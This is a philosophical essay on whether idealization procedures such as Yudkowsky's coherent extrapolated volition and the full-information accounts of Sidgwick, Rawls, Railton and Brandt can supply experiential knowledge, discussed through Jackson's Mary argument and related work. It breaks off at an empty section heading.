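# Experiential knowledge in idealized reflection and extrapolated volition

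## What idealization procedures ask for, and what facts may leave out

An idealization procedure is a rule for finding what a person would want under better conditions, such as having more knowledge or more time to think. Philosophers use such rules to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. In AI safety, one well-known proposal would use a rule of this kind to choose the goal of a very powerful AI. Nearly every version requires the person to know more, but some knowledge does not obviously fit on a list of true sentences. Someone who has read a great deal about prisons seems to know less about what a winter in prison is like than someone who has spent one there. This second person has *experiential knowledge*, which is knowledge of what it is like to undergo something, whatever that knowledge turns out to consist in.

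In the simplest case of idealization, facts are enough. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky holds that in one sense Fred wants box B, and uses the word *volition* for that sense. Fred would only need to learn where the diamond is to ask for box B.

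Yudkowsky gives four ways to describe what would be wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed with A and happier with B. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along and named A only as a guess. And he would have chosen B if he had known a simple fact. In the diamond case, it hardly matters which description we prefer, because they all lead to box B.

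Now suppose that box B holds ten years in a monastery, and that Fred, who has never spent a day in one, wants nothing to do with it. An outsider might predict that Fred would be happier there and glad of it afterwards. The outsider would be predicting Fred's *verdict*, meaning what he would prefer or judge after the experience, and could do so from statistics about monks without knowing what monastic life is like. It is much less clear that Fred already wants the monastery under some other description, or that he could learn some fact today that would make him choose it.

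Yudkowsky thought that facts would sometimes not be enough. A few lines later he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and whose volition must be extrapolated to work out what the code of a safe AI should look like. This Fred "needs more than knowledge of simple facts". He has to acquire skills and answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. The education would take years, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the men he might become. Yudkowsky uses *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, and *spread* for how unpredictable the extrapolation is. The diamond example involves a short distance, though the monastery example probably does not.

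### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would wish under improved conditions. Yudkowsky states it in one sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each clause.

| Clause, in the 2004 wording | What Yudkowsky means by it |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have facts they now lack, such as which box holds the diamond. |
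| "thought faster" | People think for longer, or think better. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | People have changed in ways they now wish to change, for instance by hating less. |
| "had grown up farther together" | The extrapolation includes people's influence on one another, and does not treat each as if alone in a padded cell. |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Where the outcome is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open. |
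| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Strong and settled wishes weigh more than weak, confused ones, so a bare majority does not decide. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only those desires count that the person would want to count. |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The process can revise or replace itself. |

Yudkowsky explains "knew more" only by returning to the example of Fred and the boxes, with one complication. This Fred refuses even to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would still be indignant on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition *muddled*, his word for self-contradiction, and does not try to settle it. The only knowledge at stake is the diamond's location, so the explanation neither excludes experiential knowledge nor provides for it.

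Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with a person who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, they would find and prefer a method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. He also uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter, by adding neurons or computing power to the processes a person already has. The person need not learn anything new from outside during that week, so thinking faster helps with an unfamiliar experience only if they could work out what it is like from what they already know.

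The most concrete account of extrapolation is in the questions and answers at the end of the essay. The first question is how to extrapolate, and whether it is done by looking for trends in the wishes of present and past humans. Yudkowsky answers that he has in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The ideal that the AI approximates is what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person think for a year, and then watched what they believed "after growing up for fifty years".

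Fifty years of growing up would have to include work, illness and other people, and presumably much that the person has never tried. So the 2004 ideal could supply experiential knowledge, although Yudkowsky does not present it that way and does not specify which fifty years he means. Someone who spent them at sea would learn different things from someone who spent them nursing the sick. Yudkowsky suspects that most fine details about individuals will only add spread, or will fail to cohere with the rest of humanity, and that the AI could then ignore them. That is easier to accept about tastes in food than about experiences that change what a person cares about.

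The channel is harder to find in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page from a website about directing AI toward human goals. It lists three directions of extrapolation for a single person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which covers self-knowledge and some self-control. The added knowledge is of "declarative facts and expected outcomes". In the page's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because you assume your friend would want it if they knew what you know. As in Fred's case, the missing knowledge is a single fact about what a container holds.

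Growing up appears neither among the three directions nor in the summary at the top of the page, so on a strict reading the fifty years are no longer included. "Expected outcomes" may restore something, since one expected outcome of entering a monastery is that people like Fred tend to be glad they did, but this supplies only a verdict. Yudkowsky described a similar procedure in a comment on a post co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong. The procedure separates a person's basic values from their beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with the AI's, and runs the decision again. This saves a man who is about to drink bleach because he believes it is water. It is hard to see how it would help a man who needs to know what something is like, unless that knowledge is among the beliefs the AI can give him.

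### Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton

Older philosophical theories gave the idealized person more. These *full-information accounts* hold that a person's good is what they would want, or want for themselves, if fully informed. Their proponents repeatedly added something besides information.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, considered a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Sidgwick thought the bad effects have too little influence on the man's present desire because they are "fore-seen" but "not fore-felt". He therefore ties the desirable to what someone would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having the thing. A man's good on the whole is then what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. Sidgwick included "now" because some conduct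 alters what people want. A man can live to his death as a "contented pig" and never regret it, so he would pass a test based only on later regret. (Yudkowsky's second way of describing Fred's mistake is a test of that kind.) Sidgwick found this definition admissible, but he preferred to identify a person's good with what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999; first published 1971) adapted Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. On his account, the best plan for a person is the one they would choose if they knew every relevant fact and had considered "what it would be like to carry out these plans". Rawls lists these two requirements together, as though anyone who knew the facts could work out what living a plan would be like by reflecting carefully.

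Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes the informed person in more detail. Railton imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with all the facts about his body, mind, circumstances and history, and the laws that govern them. The result is A+, who has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment". A+ then considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's place. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels wretched and craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear liquids that would help. He would still want Lonnie to want the liquids.

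Railton also defined a person's good, in a passage Loeb (1995) quotes, as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his situation while "fully and vividly informed" about it and about himself, and made no errors in reasoning. Like Richard Brandt in a related theory of rational desire, Railton evidently wanted more than a list of facts, since he included "vividly", but it is hard to tell how much more.

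The informed self in these later theories is an *ideal advisor*, whose wishes for the actual person determine or reveal what is good for that person. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives two examples that show why philosophers moved to an advisor and what the move leaves unexplained. In the first, a man longs for cherry pie, unaware that he has developed an allergy to cherries. Learning that one fact would probably put him off the pie. The second comes from the philosopher James Griffin, who has never acquired the taste for caviar. A fully informed Griffin might want caviar, but giving it to the actual Griffin would do him no good. If the informed Griffin instead chooses on behalf of the uninformed one, he can sensibly withhold the caviar, so the advisor theory gets the right answer. But it does not explain how the informed Griffin came to know the taste, since reading about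 caviar seems insufficient.

Railton noticed two difficulties that matter more when the procedure includes experiences. Giving a person all this information may disturb their psychology and so change the desires it was meant to reveal. He also suggests that one might get from A to A+ through many small, easily predicted changes of belief. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he admits is "a big 'if'". The procedure has *order-dependence* if the same experiences in a different order would leave a person with different values. A new belief about milk is unlikely to cause much trouble in either way, but ten years in a monastery might.

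### Defining a person's good and estimating it

Rawls's and Railton's theories have a different purpose from Yudkowsky's proposal, CEV, although they resemble it. According to crazy88 and a co-author, an ideal advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for a person, while CEV, applied to one person, is a technique for finding out what is good for them with reasonable accuracy. Rawls considers both ideas, writing that the plan a person would adopt with full information "determines his real good", whereas actual people have at most a reasonable belief about where their good lies.

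How serious an objection is depends on whether idealization is meant as a definition or an estimate. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one person for whom full information is impossible, or for whom it yields an absurd answer, counts against the whole theory. The objections of David Sobel and Rosati (1995), about what an all-knowing advisor would have to live through, therefore threaten the philosophers' definitions first. For an estimate, the same gap may be one more source of error. Practical objections matter more for estimates. Railton's theory does not require anyone to build A+, so it does not matter that nobody could. The designer of a CEV procedure, however, needs a calculation that finishes, and has to worry about what happens to anyone inside it.

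This only partly helps CEV, because the AI can estimate a person's wishes only if there is a fact about them to estimate. Yudkowsky makes a related point that a programmer can approximate good chess moves because winning is exactly defined, even though no computer can search every game. If there is no fact about what Fred would want after all the relevant experience, because the answer depends on which monastery he enters and what he did beforehand, then the AI's answer cannot be nearly right. Yudkowsky's fallback is to leave options open where extrapolations diverge, and to let the attempt fail visibly and safely if they diverge too much. That seems a reasonable way to handle a few stubborn questions, but little of the proposal is left if differences in experience make extrapolations diverge on most important questions.

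Railton fits the division less neatly than the others. He holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's constitution, tastes and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink them because he sees those facts, and his wanting does not make the liquids good. Railton is still offering a definition, since he equates a person's good with whatever satisfies interests grounded in such facts. But a flaw in the advisor might make his wants a less reliable guide to Lonnie's good without changing what that good is.

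### Kinds of knowledge and ways of supplying them

Philosophers commonly separate three kinds of knowledge. *Propositional knowledge* is knowledge that something is the case, such as that the last train leaves at 11:40, and can be stated in a sentence. *Know-how* is the ability to do something, such as swim. *Acquaintance* is familiarity from direct contact, such as knowing a friend's voice from having heard it. Arbital's "declarative facts" are propositional knowledge, and the skills that Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer has to acquire are know-how. Philosophers disagree about where experiential knowledge belongs, and the answer affects which methods could supply it. The three candidates are *granting* the experience, *simulating* someone who has it, and *describing* it.

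Granting means that the idealized person has the experience within the counterfactual. In the story that defines his informed self, Griffin trains his palate and eats the caviar, and Yudkowsky's fifty years of growing up work the same way. No one doubts that the person would then know what the experience is like. But the idealized person must also still speak for the original one. This requires some principle for choosing the experiences and their order, since no one can have all of them and some change people for the worse.

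Simulating means computing what a person who had the experience would think or want. Granting the experience is enough for a philosopher defining Griffin's good, who can simply stipulate that the informed Griffin has eaten caviar. An AI that has to act on the result must find out what he would say next, so it needs a simulation accurate enough to get that right. If only the verdict matters, a fairly coarse model might do, much as the outsider could predict from statistics that Fred would come to like the monastery. If accuracy requires a model so detailed that something in it tastes the caviar, the AI may have created a person to answer its question. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2004 and left it unresolved.

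Describing means giving the idealized person facts, reports or images of the experience without the experience itself. Fred would get the monastery's timetable, photographs of the cells, and letters from monks who stayed and monks who left. Description is the least intrusive of the three methods, and the only one that fits Arbital's wording as it stands. It has to lead Fred to the preference he would have if he knew what monastic life was like, by informing him rather than by influencing his feelings. Whether even a perfect description could do that depends on whether what an experience teaches is a fact that a sentence can state.

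## Mary and the color red: is what experience teaches a fact?

Philosophers have argued over this question for four decades, mostly by discussing a thought experiment from Jackson (1982), *The Qualia Problem*. Mary is a scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and has acquired all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees red for the first time.

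Most people seem to agree that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes a survey in which 82% of respondents gave that answer. Mary has a rough real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialized in color vision but saw no colors at all.

Jackson was arguing against *physicalism*, the view that everything is physical. We can idealize Fred, the man who has never spent a day in a monastery, without deciding whether physicalism is true. But each reply to Jackson includes a theory of what Mary gains when she leaves the room, and so of what Fred would still lack if he had only the facts.

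### The knowledge argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and three conclusions:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human color vision.
2. So she knows every physical fact about it.
3. Before her release, there is something about human color vision that she does not know.
4. So there is some fact about it that she does not know.
5. So some facts about human color vision are not physical.

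Anyone who accepts 2 and 4 must accept 5. A few philosophers resist the step from 1 to 2, but most of the dispute is about premise 3 and the step from 3 to 4. The step from 3 to 4 is open to doubt because a person may gain knowledge without learning a new fact. Suppose John is in Amsterdam, has forgotten that he is John, and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realizes "I am in Amsterdam", he gains new knowledge, yet many philosophers would say that he has learned no new fact.

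Some philosophers deny premise 3. Daniel Dennett argued that someone who really knew everything physical about color could work out what red looks like and could not be fooled by a blue banana. Jackson later came to a similar view, concluding in *Postscript on Qualia* that the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world. If that is right, "knew more" and "thought faster" might together be enough for Mary. It is hard to believe they would be enough for everyone, because a person whose eyes and brain never supported vision could apparently learn the same physics and still be unable to imagine blue. In a 2003 passage collected in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), Jackson still accepts that Mary enters a new kind of mental state on her release, and that knowing what that state is like is presumably being able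 to recognize, remember and imagine it.

Mary's release also combines two kinds of progress, which Martine Nida-Rümelin separated in a variant about a woman named Marianna. Marianna moves from her black-and-white room into one with abstract paintings and colored chairs, but no bananas or pictures of the sky. In a sense, she now knows blue when she sees it. But she may still wonder which of four colored slides matches the sky as other people see it, and she could guess red. Fred would be in Marianna's position if an idealization procedure gave him a period of silence and early rising without telling him how these fit into a monk's life.

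### Four accounts of what Mary gains

Jackson argued in 1982 that Mary learns a fact of a kind the physical sciences leave out. He supported this with a second case, about a man who sees two colors where everyone else sees one red. The man sorts tomatoes into the same two groups every time, even after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded. Studying his eyes and brain does not tell us what the extra color is like. The usual objection, which John's case illustrates, is that someone can lack knowledge without lacking any facts. Daniel Stoljar adds that none of us has complete physical knowledge, so our confidence about what Mary could deduce may only reflect our ignorance.

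On Jackson's early view, Mary lacks a fact, so "knew more" already covers what she is missing. But if no physical description entails that fact, a longer physical description will not give it to her. In Jackson's story of a man who sees an extra color, people learn about the color when surgeons transplant his optical system into someone else, who can then experience it by looking at a tomato.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis denied that Mary learns any fact. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued that knowing what an experience is like is having the ability to remember, imagine and recognize it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, had given a slightly different list that included the ability to predict one's own behavior by experimenting in imagination. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can easily say whether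 they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

Lewis compares us to a machine that combines two devices. One is a data bank that stores the information it receives and draws inferences from it. The other makes a template whenever it encounters a pattern, and uses the template to recognize that pattern later. Nothing in this design suggests the machine could also make templates from stored descriptions. When it encounters a pattern that it already has a full description of, it gains the ability to recognize the pattern but no new information.

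On Lewis's view, a "knew more" clause that only adds information, however much, won't give Mary what she lacks. It would have to supply a skill, as Yudkowsky's education of the hunter-gatherer does. Being able to predict one's own choices also comes very close to knowing what an idealization procedure is meant to find out. If Fred could imagine the monastery well enough to predict whether he would stay for a second year, his prediction would supply much of the answer.

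Earl Conee objected that a person can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. If Mary had no visual imagination, she would surely still know what red is like while staring at her first tomato, although she could not picture it then or later. Conee's other example is Martha, who is very good at visualizing shades that lie between ones she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, both of which she knows. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee holds that she does not know what it is like until she does so. An idealization procedure can easily handle Martha's case by having her imagine the shade. The Mary who cannot visualize is a harder case, because the procedure could show her red, but she might have little left to consult once she looked away.

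Conee himself holds that Mary gains *acquaintance* with red, which requires only having the experience and noticing it. On this account the clause has to grant the experience, since neither facts nor skills can replace it. The best objection is that Mary could say, as Cath (2024) points out in *Knowing What It Is Like*, that she had always wondered what it is like to see red, and now she knows. People wonder about the answers to questions, so Mary seems to have learned an answer as well as become acquainted with a color.

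Acquaintance may also be short-lived. Cath considers a compromise on which Conee is right about what we know during an experience and Lewis is right about what we know afterwards. On this view, a person who had lived through twenty different experiences would be acquainted with at most the current one, and would have to rely on memory and imagination to compare it with the others.

The remaining account is the most popular among physicalists. On this view Mary gains new knowledge of an old fact, much as Lois Lane knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can, though they are the same man. Mary already knew the relevant fact about red under a scientific concept, and on seeing red she comes to know it under a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about an experience that people normally get from having it. Against this, Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*,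 mention Derek Ball's argument that Mary could already have such concepts before she sees red. The comparison also has a problem. Lois has two concepts of one man because he shows her different features as a reporter and as a superhero. If Mary likewise discovers a new feature of red when she sees it, that feature seems to be something her facts left out.

If the old-fact account is right, an AI could give Fred every truth about monastic life and still leave him ignorant in the way that matters, because he would hold those truths under the wrong concepts. This is a problem for the procedure that replaces a person's beliefs with the AI's. If the AI has never had the experience either, it may have complete and accurate beliefs and still lack the concept Fred needs.

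### Gaining the ability without the experience

On all of these accounts, Mary is unlikely to learn what red is like by reading. Lewis held that experience is the best teacher of what something is like, but that it need not be the only one. Advanced neuroscience, or magic, might put someone into the same physical state as a person who has smelled a skunk. Lewis assumed that they would then know what the smell is like without ever having smelled it. He had mentioned this possibility in 1983, in a parenthesis about artificially produced "counterfeit traces" of an experience.

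There is a case for saying that this adds knowledge rather than granting an experience under another name, since nobody smells anything during the operation. And on Lewis's account, knowing what a skunk smells like consists only in having the abilities, so how someone got them shouldn't matter. An example from Cath supports this. A usually reliable source tells Mary that a cupboard contains thousands of envelopes, each with a red sheet of paper inside. In fact all but one of the sheets are green, and Mary happens to pick the red one. On many theories, luck of that kind prevents a true belief from being knowledge. Yet Mary does seem to know what red is like, and she could now pick out the red tube from an unlabeled box of paints.

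The case for calling it an experience becomes stronger once the person uses the new ability. On Cath's account, imagining a taste has some of the same felt qualities as tasting it, usually in a weaker form. A perfect imagining would be indistinguishable from the taste itself. So a person given the ability to imagine the smell of a skunk would faintly smell it the first time they used the ability. This would matter much more if the ability were to imagine being tortured. Conee would presumably say that the knowledge begins with this first act of imagining, as it did for Martha.

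Using this method in an idealization procedure would raise two other complications. The altered person might falsely believe they remember a skunk they never met. The procedure was supposed to remove false beliefs, so they would need to be told where the apparent memory came from. The more serious complication is that a long experience, such as ten years in a monastery, would probably change what Fred cares about as well as what he can imagine. Copying the whole resulting brain state would copy the changed values too, and it would then be hard to see what difference it made that Fred had skipped the ten years. Copying only the abilities would avoid this if they can be separated from the values, but Lewis's skunk example doesn't show that they can. I would be stretching the word to call the operation an "experience" when it supplies only a smell, but "granting" an experience seems the more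 accurate description when it supplies the effects of a decade of someone's life.

### How much testimony can give

Lewis's route needs a technology that nobody has. In the meantime people do try to tell each other what things are like. Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran, wrote a book meant to explain going to war to readers who never have, including young people thinking of enlisting. If experience were the only teacher, his project would be hopeless. Cath thinks it is not, because knowing what something is like comes in grades:

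- *Gold*: Mary knows of some feeling that it is a way it feels to go to war, and her concept of that feeling comes from attending to her own experiences of war.
- *Silver*: she knows this through a concept that comes from different but relevantly similar experiences. She might have worked on an ambulance, treating terrible injuries and people in shock.
- *Bronze*: she knows it only from books, films or other people.

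Testimony can pass on bronze knowledge directly. Silver knowledge requires an ability to imagine, so testimony can only help someone with the right past experiences acquire it. The former ambulance officer, for example, learns from reading Marlantes which of her memories to draw on and how to alter them. According to Cath, we usually deny that readers know what war is like because "knows what it is like" normally implies the abilities Lewis described, and these rarely come from reading alone.

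The grades do not always track how well someone can imagine the experience. A person who has often been in a room but cannot form mental images may imagine it less well than a good visualizer who has seen only a photograph. Granting an experience once may not be enough. Cath borrows an example from Lee (2023) in which a woman raised without color spends five minutes a day with 100 labeled shades of red, then has to identify them without labels. She would do badly on the first day and much better by the hundredth.

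The same description therefore gives different people different knowledge, which is awkward for idealization. If an AI gave Marlantes's book to the ambulance officer and to someone who had led a quiet life, both would learn the same facts, but they would differ greatly in what they could imagine. To make them equal, the AI would have to give the second person some of the officer's past experience.

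### Milkshakes, red and the third dimension

How far silver knowledge extends depends on what an experience is made of. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge*, by Ongchoco, Davis, the philosopher L. A. Paul and colleagues, compares two examples. Someone who has tasted avocados, raspberries and milkshakes can probably imagine an avocado-raspberry milkshake without trying one, but a colorblind person cannot imagine red by combining colors they already see. The paper explains the difference with *natural experience kinds*, groups of experiences that feel alike. The milkshake is a new variant of a familiar kind, whereas red belongs to a new kind.

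To measure this, the researchers simulated an agent on a flat ten-by-ten grid. The agent had to identify which of four rectangles was present, and could see each one only edge-on. It received a small penalty for moving, a large reward for a correct guess and a large penalty for a wrong one. Once the agent had learned a good strategy, the researchers either added a third dimension, so that it could jump up and look down, or enlarged the flat grid to twelve by twelve. They then compared its learning time with that of a control agent whose old strategy they had scrambled. If the old knowledge gave no advantage, they took this as the sign of a new kind of experience.

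| Change to the world | Learning time with old strategy intact | Learning time with old strategy scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Third dimension added | 6.70 seconds | 6.78 seconds |
| Flat grid enlarged | 8.35 seconds | 73.05 seconds |

These are averages over 1,000 runs of each condition. The difference in the top row could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked 50 people to imagine having lived in the flat world all their lives. They judged the three-dimensional world harder to imagine and to describe to friends back home, and the tendency was clearer for describing.

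The simulation is weaker evidence than the examples that inspired it. "Knowledge" here means a strategy for acting, and the model does not represent how anything feels. An agent in the third dimension only has to jump and look down, which makes its old skill of walking around objects useless. A new shortcut could also make an old skill useless without teaching anyone what a new experience is like. Ongchoco and colleagues do not offer the signature as a definition, and they expect real cases to fall along a range.

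The milkshake test is still useful for sorting experiences. Description has a good chance of conveying new mixtures of familiar tastes, or Martha's cherry red. It has very little chance of conveying red to Mary, or the extra color to the rest of us. War and monastic life fall in between, since they contain many smaller experiences, some of them familiar. Fred has been cold, bored and short of sleep, but he may be unable to work out how those feel in their tenth year, or whether long silence produces some feeling he has never had. It is also uncertain how many experiences are like red. Amy Kind, who has written on imagining unfamiliar experiences, notes that apparently simple ones may turn out to have parts.

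### What language carries on its own

Research with people blind from birth can test how much someone can learn about color from talk. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked blind and sighted people about the colors of objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations and made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants seem to have learned from conversation why objects have their colors more reliably than they learned the colors themselves.

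Language models allow a comparison with far more text and, in some cases, no sensory input. *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Agreement was highest for features that do not involve the senses or movement, lower for sensory features, and lowest for motor features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual features. The models were early by present standards, so the size of the gap may have changed.

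Both studies measure knowledge Mary could have in her room. Before ever seeing red, she could rate how strongly "tomato" involves vision and explain why ripe tomatoes tend to be the same color. Good scores would therefore show plenty of bronze knowledge, but even a perfect score would not establish that a person or model knew what red is like. The low scores are more informative for a procedure that relies on description, because they suggest that words convey even knowledge *about* the senses imperfectly.

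## Vivid facts: Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) is the most developed attempt to idealize people through description alone. Brandt, an American moral philosopher, asked which of people's desires would survive if they thought hard and often about facts already available to them, rather than what they would want after new experiences. He proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people "rationally desire" in this sense. Loeb reports that he also wanted to replace "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", which he thought kept everything that was clear in the older phrase.

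### How the procedure works

Brandt called his procedure *cognitive psychotherapy*, though it needs no therapist. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt took from clinical methods only the parts in which a patient confronts facts and logic. His definitions give the procedure four steps:

1. The person picks something they desire or dislike for its own sake. To check this, they put its likely consequences out of mind and see whether the desire or aversion persists.
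2. They gather the relevant available information.
3. They represent this information to themselves repeatedly, at an appropriate time and "in an ideally vivid way".
4. If the desire survives, it is rational, and so is any new desire that the process produces. If it fades away, it was irrational.

Brandt also ruled out influence from someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. A friend may therefore tell Fred that the monks get up at four, but may not tell him that monks are admirable or put him in a trance beforehand.

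Brandt's "available" information is less than all the facts, so Rosati does not quite count his theory as a full-information account. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) explain available information as whatever a person could in theory obtain through the science of their time, and ask why truths that science has not yet established should be left out. The limit seems odd in a definition of someone's good, since a drug with an undiscovered side effect is already bad for the people taking it. It makes more sense in an estimate of someone's good, because an estimate can't be based on facts that nobody has.

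For Brandt, a fact is relevant to a desire only if thinking about it affects the desire. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives the example of a person who wants to drink themselves into oblivion and reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the desire is just as strong afterwards, the liver damage is irrelevant to it by this test. If no other fact weakens the desire either, it is rational.

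### Why some desires should fade

David Hume had argued that reason cannot criticize a desire unless it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Brandt thought that psychology offered a way around this. He summarized his theory of how desires form in a later paper, for a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), *Preferences*. Evolution has made certain events pleasant. When some other kind of event keeps occurring alongside pleasant ones, people come to want it too, which psychologists call conditioning by contiguity. The new desire then spreads to things that resemble its object. (Brandt treats hunger and thirst separately, because he thinks chemical imbalances in the body determine them.)

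If association can build a desire, breaking the association should weaken the desire. The association can break when the object repeatedly appears without the pleasant thing that used to come with it, or when the person learns to tell the two apart. Cognitive psychotherapy relies mostly on the second method, and the person learns the distinction by thinking about it. Piper gives the example of an adult who has an overwhelming craving for condensed milk because they associated it in infancy with being cared for. The craving crowds out friendship and other sources of comfort. In Brandt's procedure, this person would repeatedly remind themselves that milk and care are different things and that friends can provide the care. If the theory is right, the craving should then weaken.

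Cognitive psychotherapy might also weaken many other desires. Brandt saw this danger, and his examples were a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. Suppose a woman likes carols because she heard them in childhood along with presents and big family meals. Every evening in January she reminds herself that the singing is not the presents. Conditioning theory allows that these reminders could weaken her liking, and the same is true of almost anything people have learned to like. Brandt did not want to call all of these desires irrational, so he counted a liking as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it". If the woman still loves carols as much at the end of the month, her liking is rational, and if it has dropped by half, it was partly irrational.

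Piper objects that this limit adds nothing, because "would actually diminish" is as hypothetical as "could conceivably diminish". But the two seem to differ, since any given smoker could conceivably quit after one conversation with a doctor, though only some would. A better objection is that the limit makes the woman's rationality depend on how persistent her associations are. Brandt accepted this, noting that some desires may resist all reflection because people learned them so firmly and so early, and that these are rational by his definition. Sennett replies that an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends and still cannot stop drinking would then have a rational desire to drink.

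Sennett also doubts the clinical evidence. Many of the therapies that change desires by presenting facts also use relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because a relaxed patient takes in information more easily. Brandt's procedure requires the facts to work alone, and the success of these therapies does not show that they would.

Despite these problems, the procedure could still help Fred. In the 1998 paper, Brandt lists seven defects that reflection can expose in a preference, including generalizing from abnormal cases, being in a temporary mood, and having picked up a teacher's suggestion. Fred's dislike of monasteries might come from one cruel monk who taught him Latin. If he dwelt on how different most monks are from that man, the dislike might fade. But the first defect on Brandt's list is "inadequate representation of facts", which assumes that an adequate representation is possible.

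### One fact, many representations

Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that a person cannot confront a fact without representing it in some form, such as a sentence, a picture, a film or an imagined scene. Different representations of the same fact can move the same person differently, and the fact does not determine which of them is correct. An instruction to confront a desire with the facts is therefore incomplete. If the desire would survive the sentence but not the film, the procedure classifies it as both rational and irrational until someone chooses which representation to use.

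Piper describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but for whom 60 is too far away to worry about. Suppose this person wants to start smoking and reads an accurate leaflet explaining that patients often become breathless on the stairs and wake at night coughing. They still want to smoke. Now suppose that they instead watch an equally accurate film about the same illness. A woman stops on the fourth stair and holds the banister until she gets her breath back. That night her husband lies awake and listens to her cough. After watching the film, the 20-year-old no longer wants to smoke.

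The film contains more facts than the leaflet, such as the banister and the husband, but a longer leaflet that included them all would probably still move the reader less. A defender of Brandt could reply that the film also gives some idea of what breathlessness is like, and that this is one more fact. Whether it is depends on the dispute about Mary. On Jackson's early view, an account that really conveyed the feeling would convey a fact that the leaflet lacks, which would weaken the objection somewhat. On the view that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, the film and the leaflet can present the same facts under different concepts, which is close to what Velleman describes.

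The objection also affects which facts count as relevant. Piper's drinker was unmoved by the medical journal, so the liver damage counts as irrelevant. A week beside a cousin dying of liver damage might shake the same drinker, and then it would count as relevant. Brandt needs to know which facts are relevant before he can say what the person should represent, but he cannot know this until he has settled how the person will represent them.

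Brandt might have avoided this problem if he had treated his procedure as a way to detect which desires are rational. Piper distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, certain desires are rational whether or not anyone applies the test, and confronting the facts helps a person see which. On the second, which Piper attributes to Brandt, a rational desire is simply one that survives the test. If the first reading were right, we could look for the medium that detects rational desires most accurately. On Brandt's version, no medium is more accurate than another, because each one creates its own set of rational desires.

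An AI that extrapolates a person's wishes would face the same choice, because even the plain facts in Arbital's version of CEV have to enter the person's mind in some form. This is true even when the AI inserts beliefs directly, since someone can hold the belief that smokers die of lung cancer as a bare sentence or as a mental image of a particular hospital ward. If the AI or its designers choose the form, they gain some control over what the person ends up wanting, even if everything they tell the person is true.

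### What "vivid" could mean

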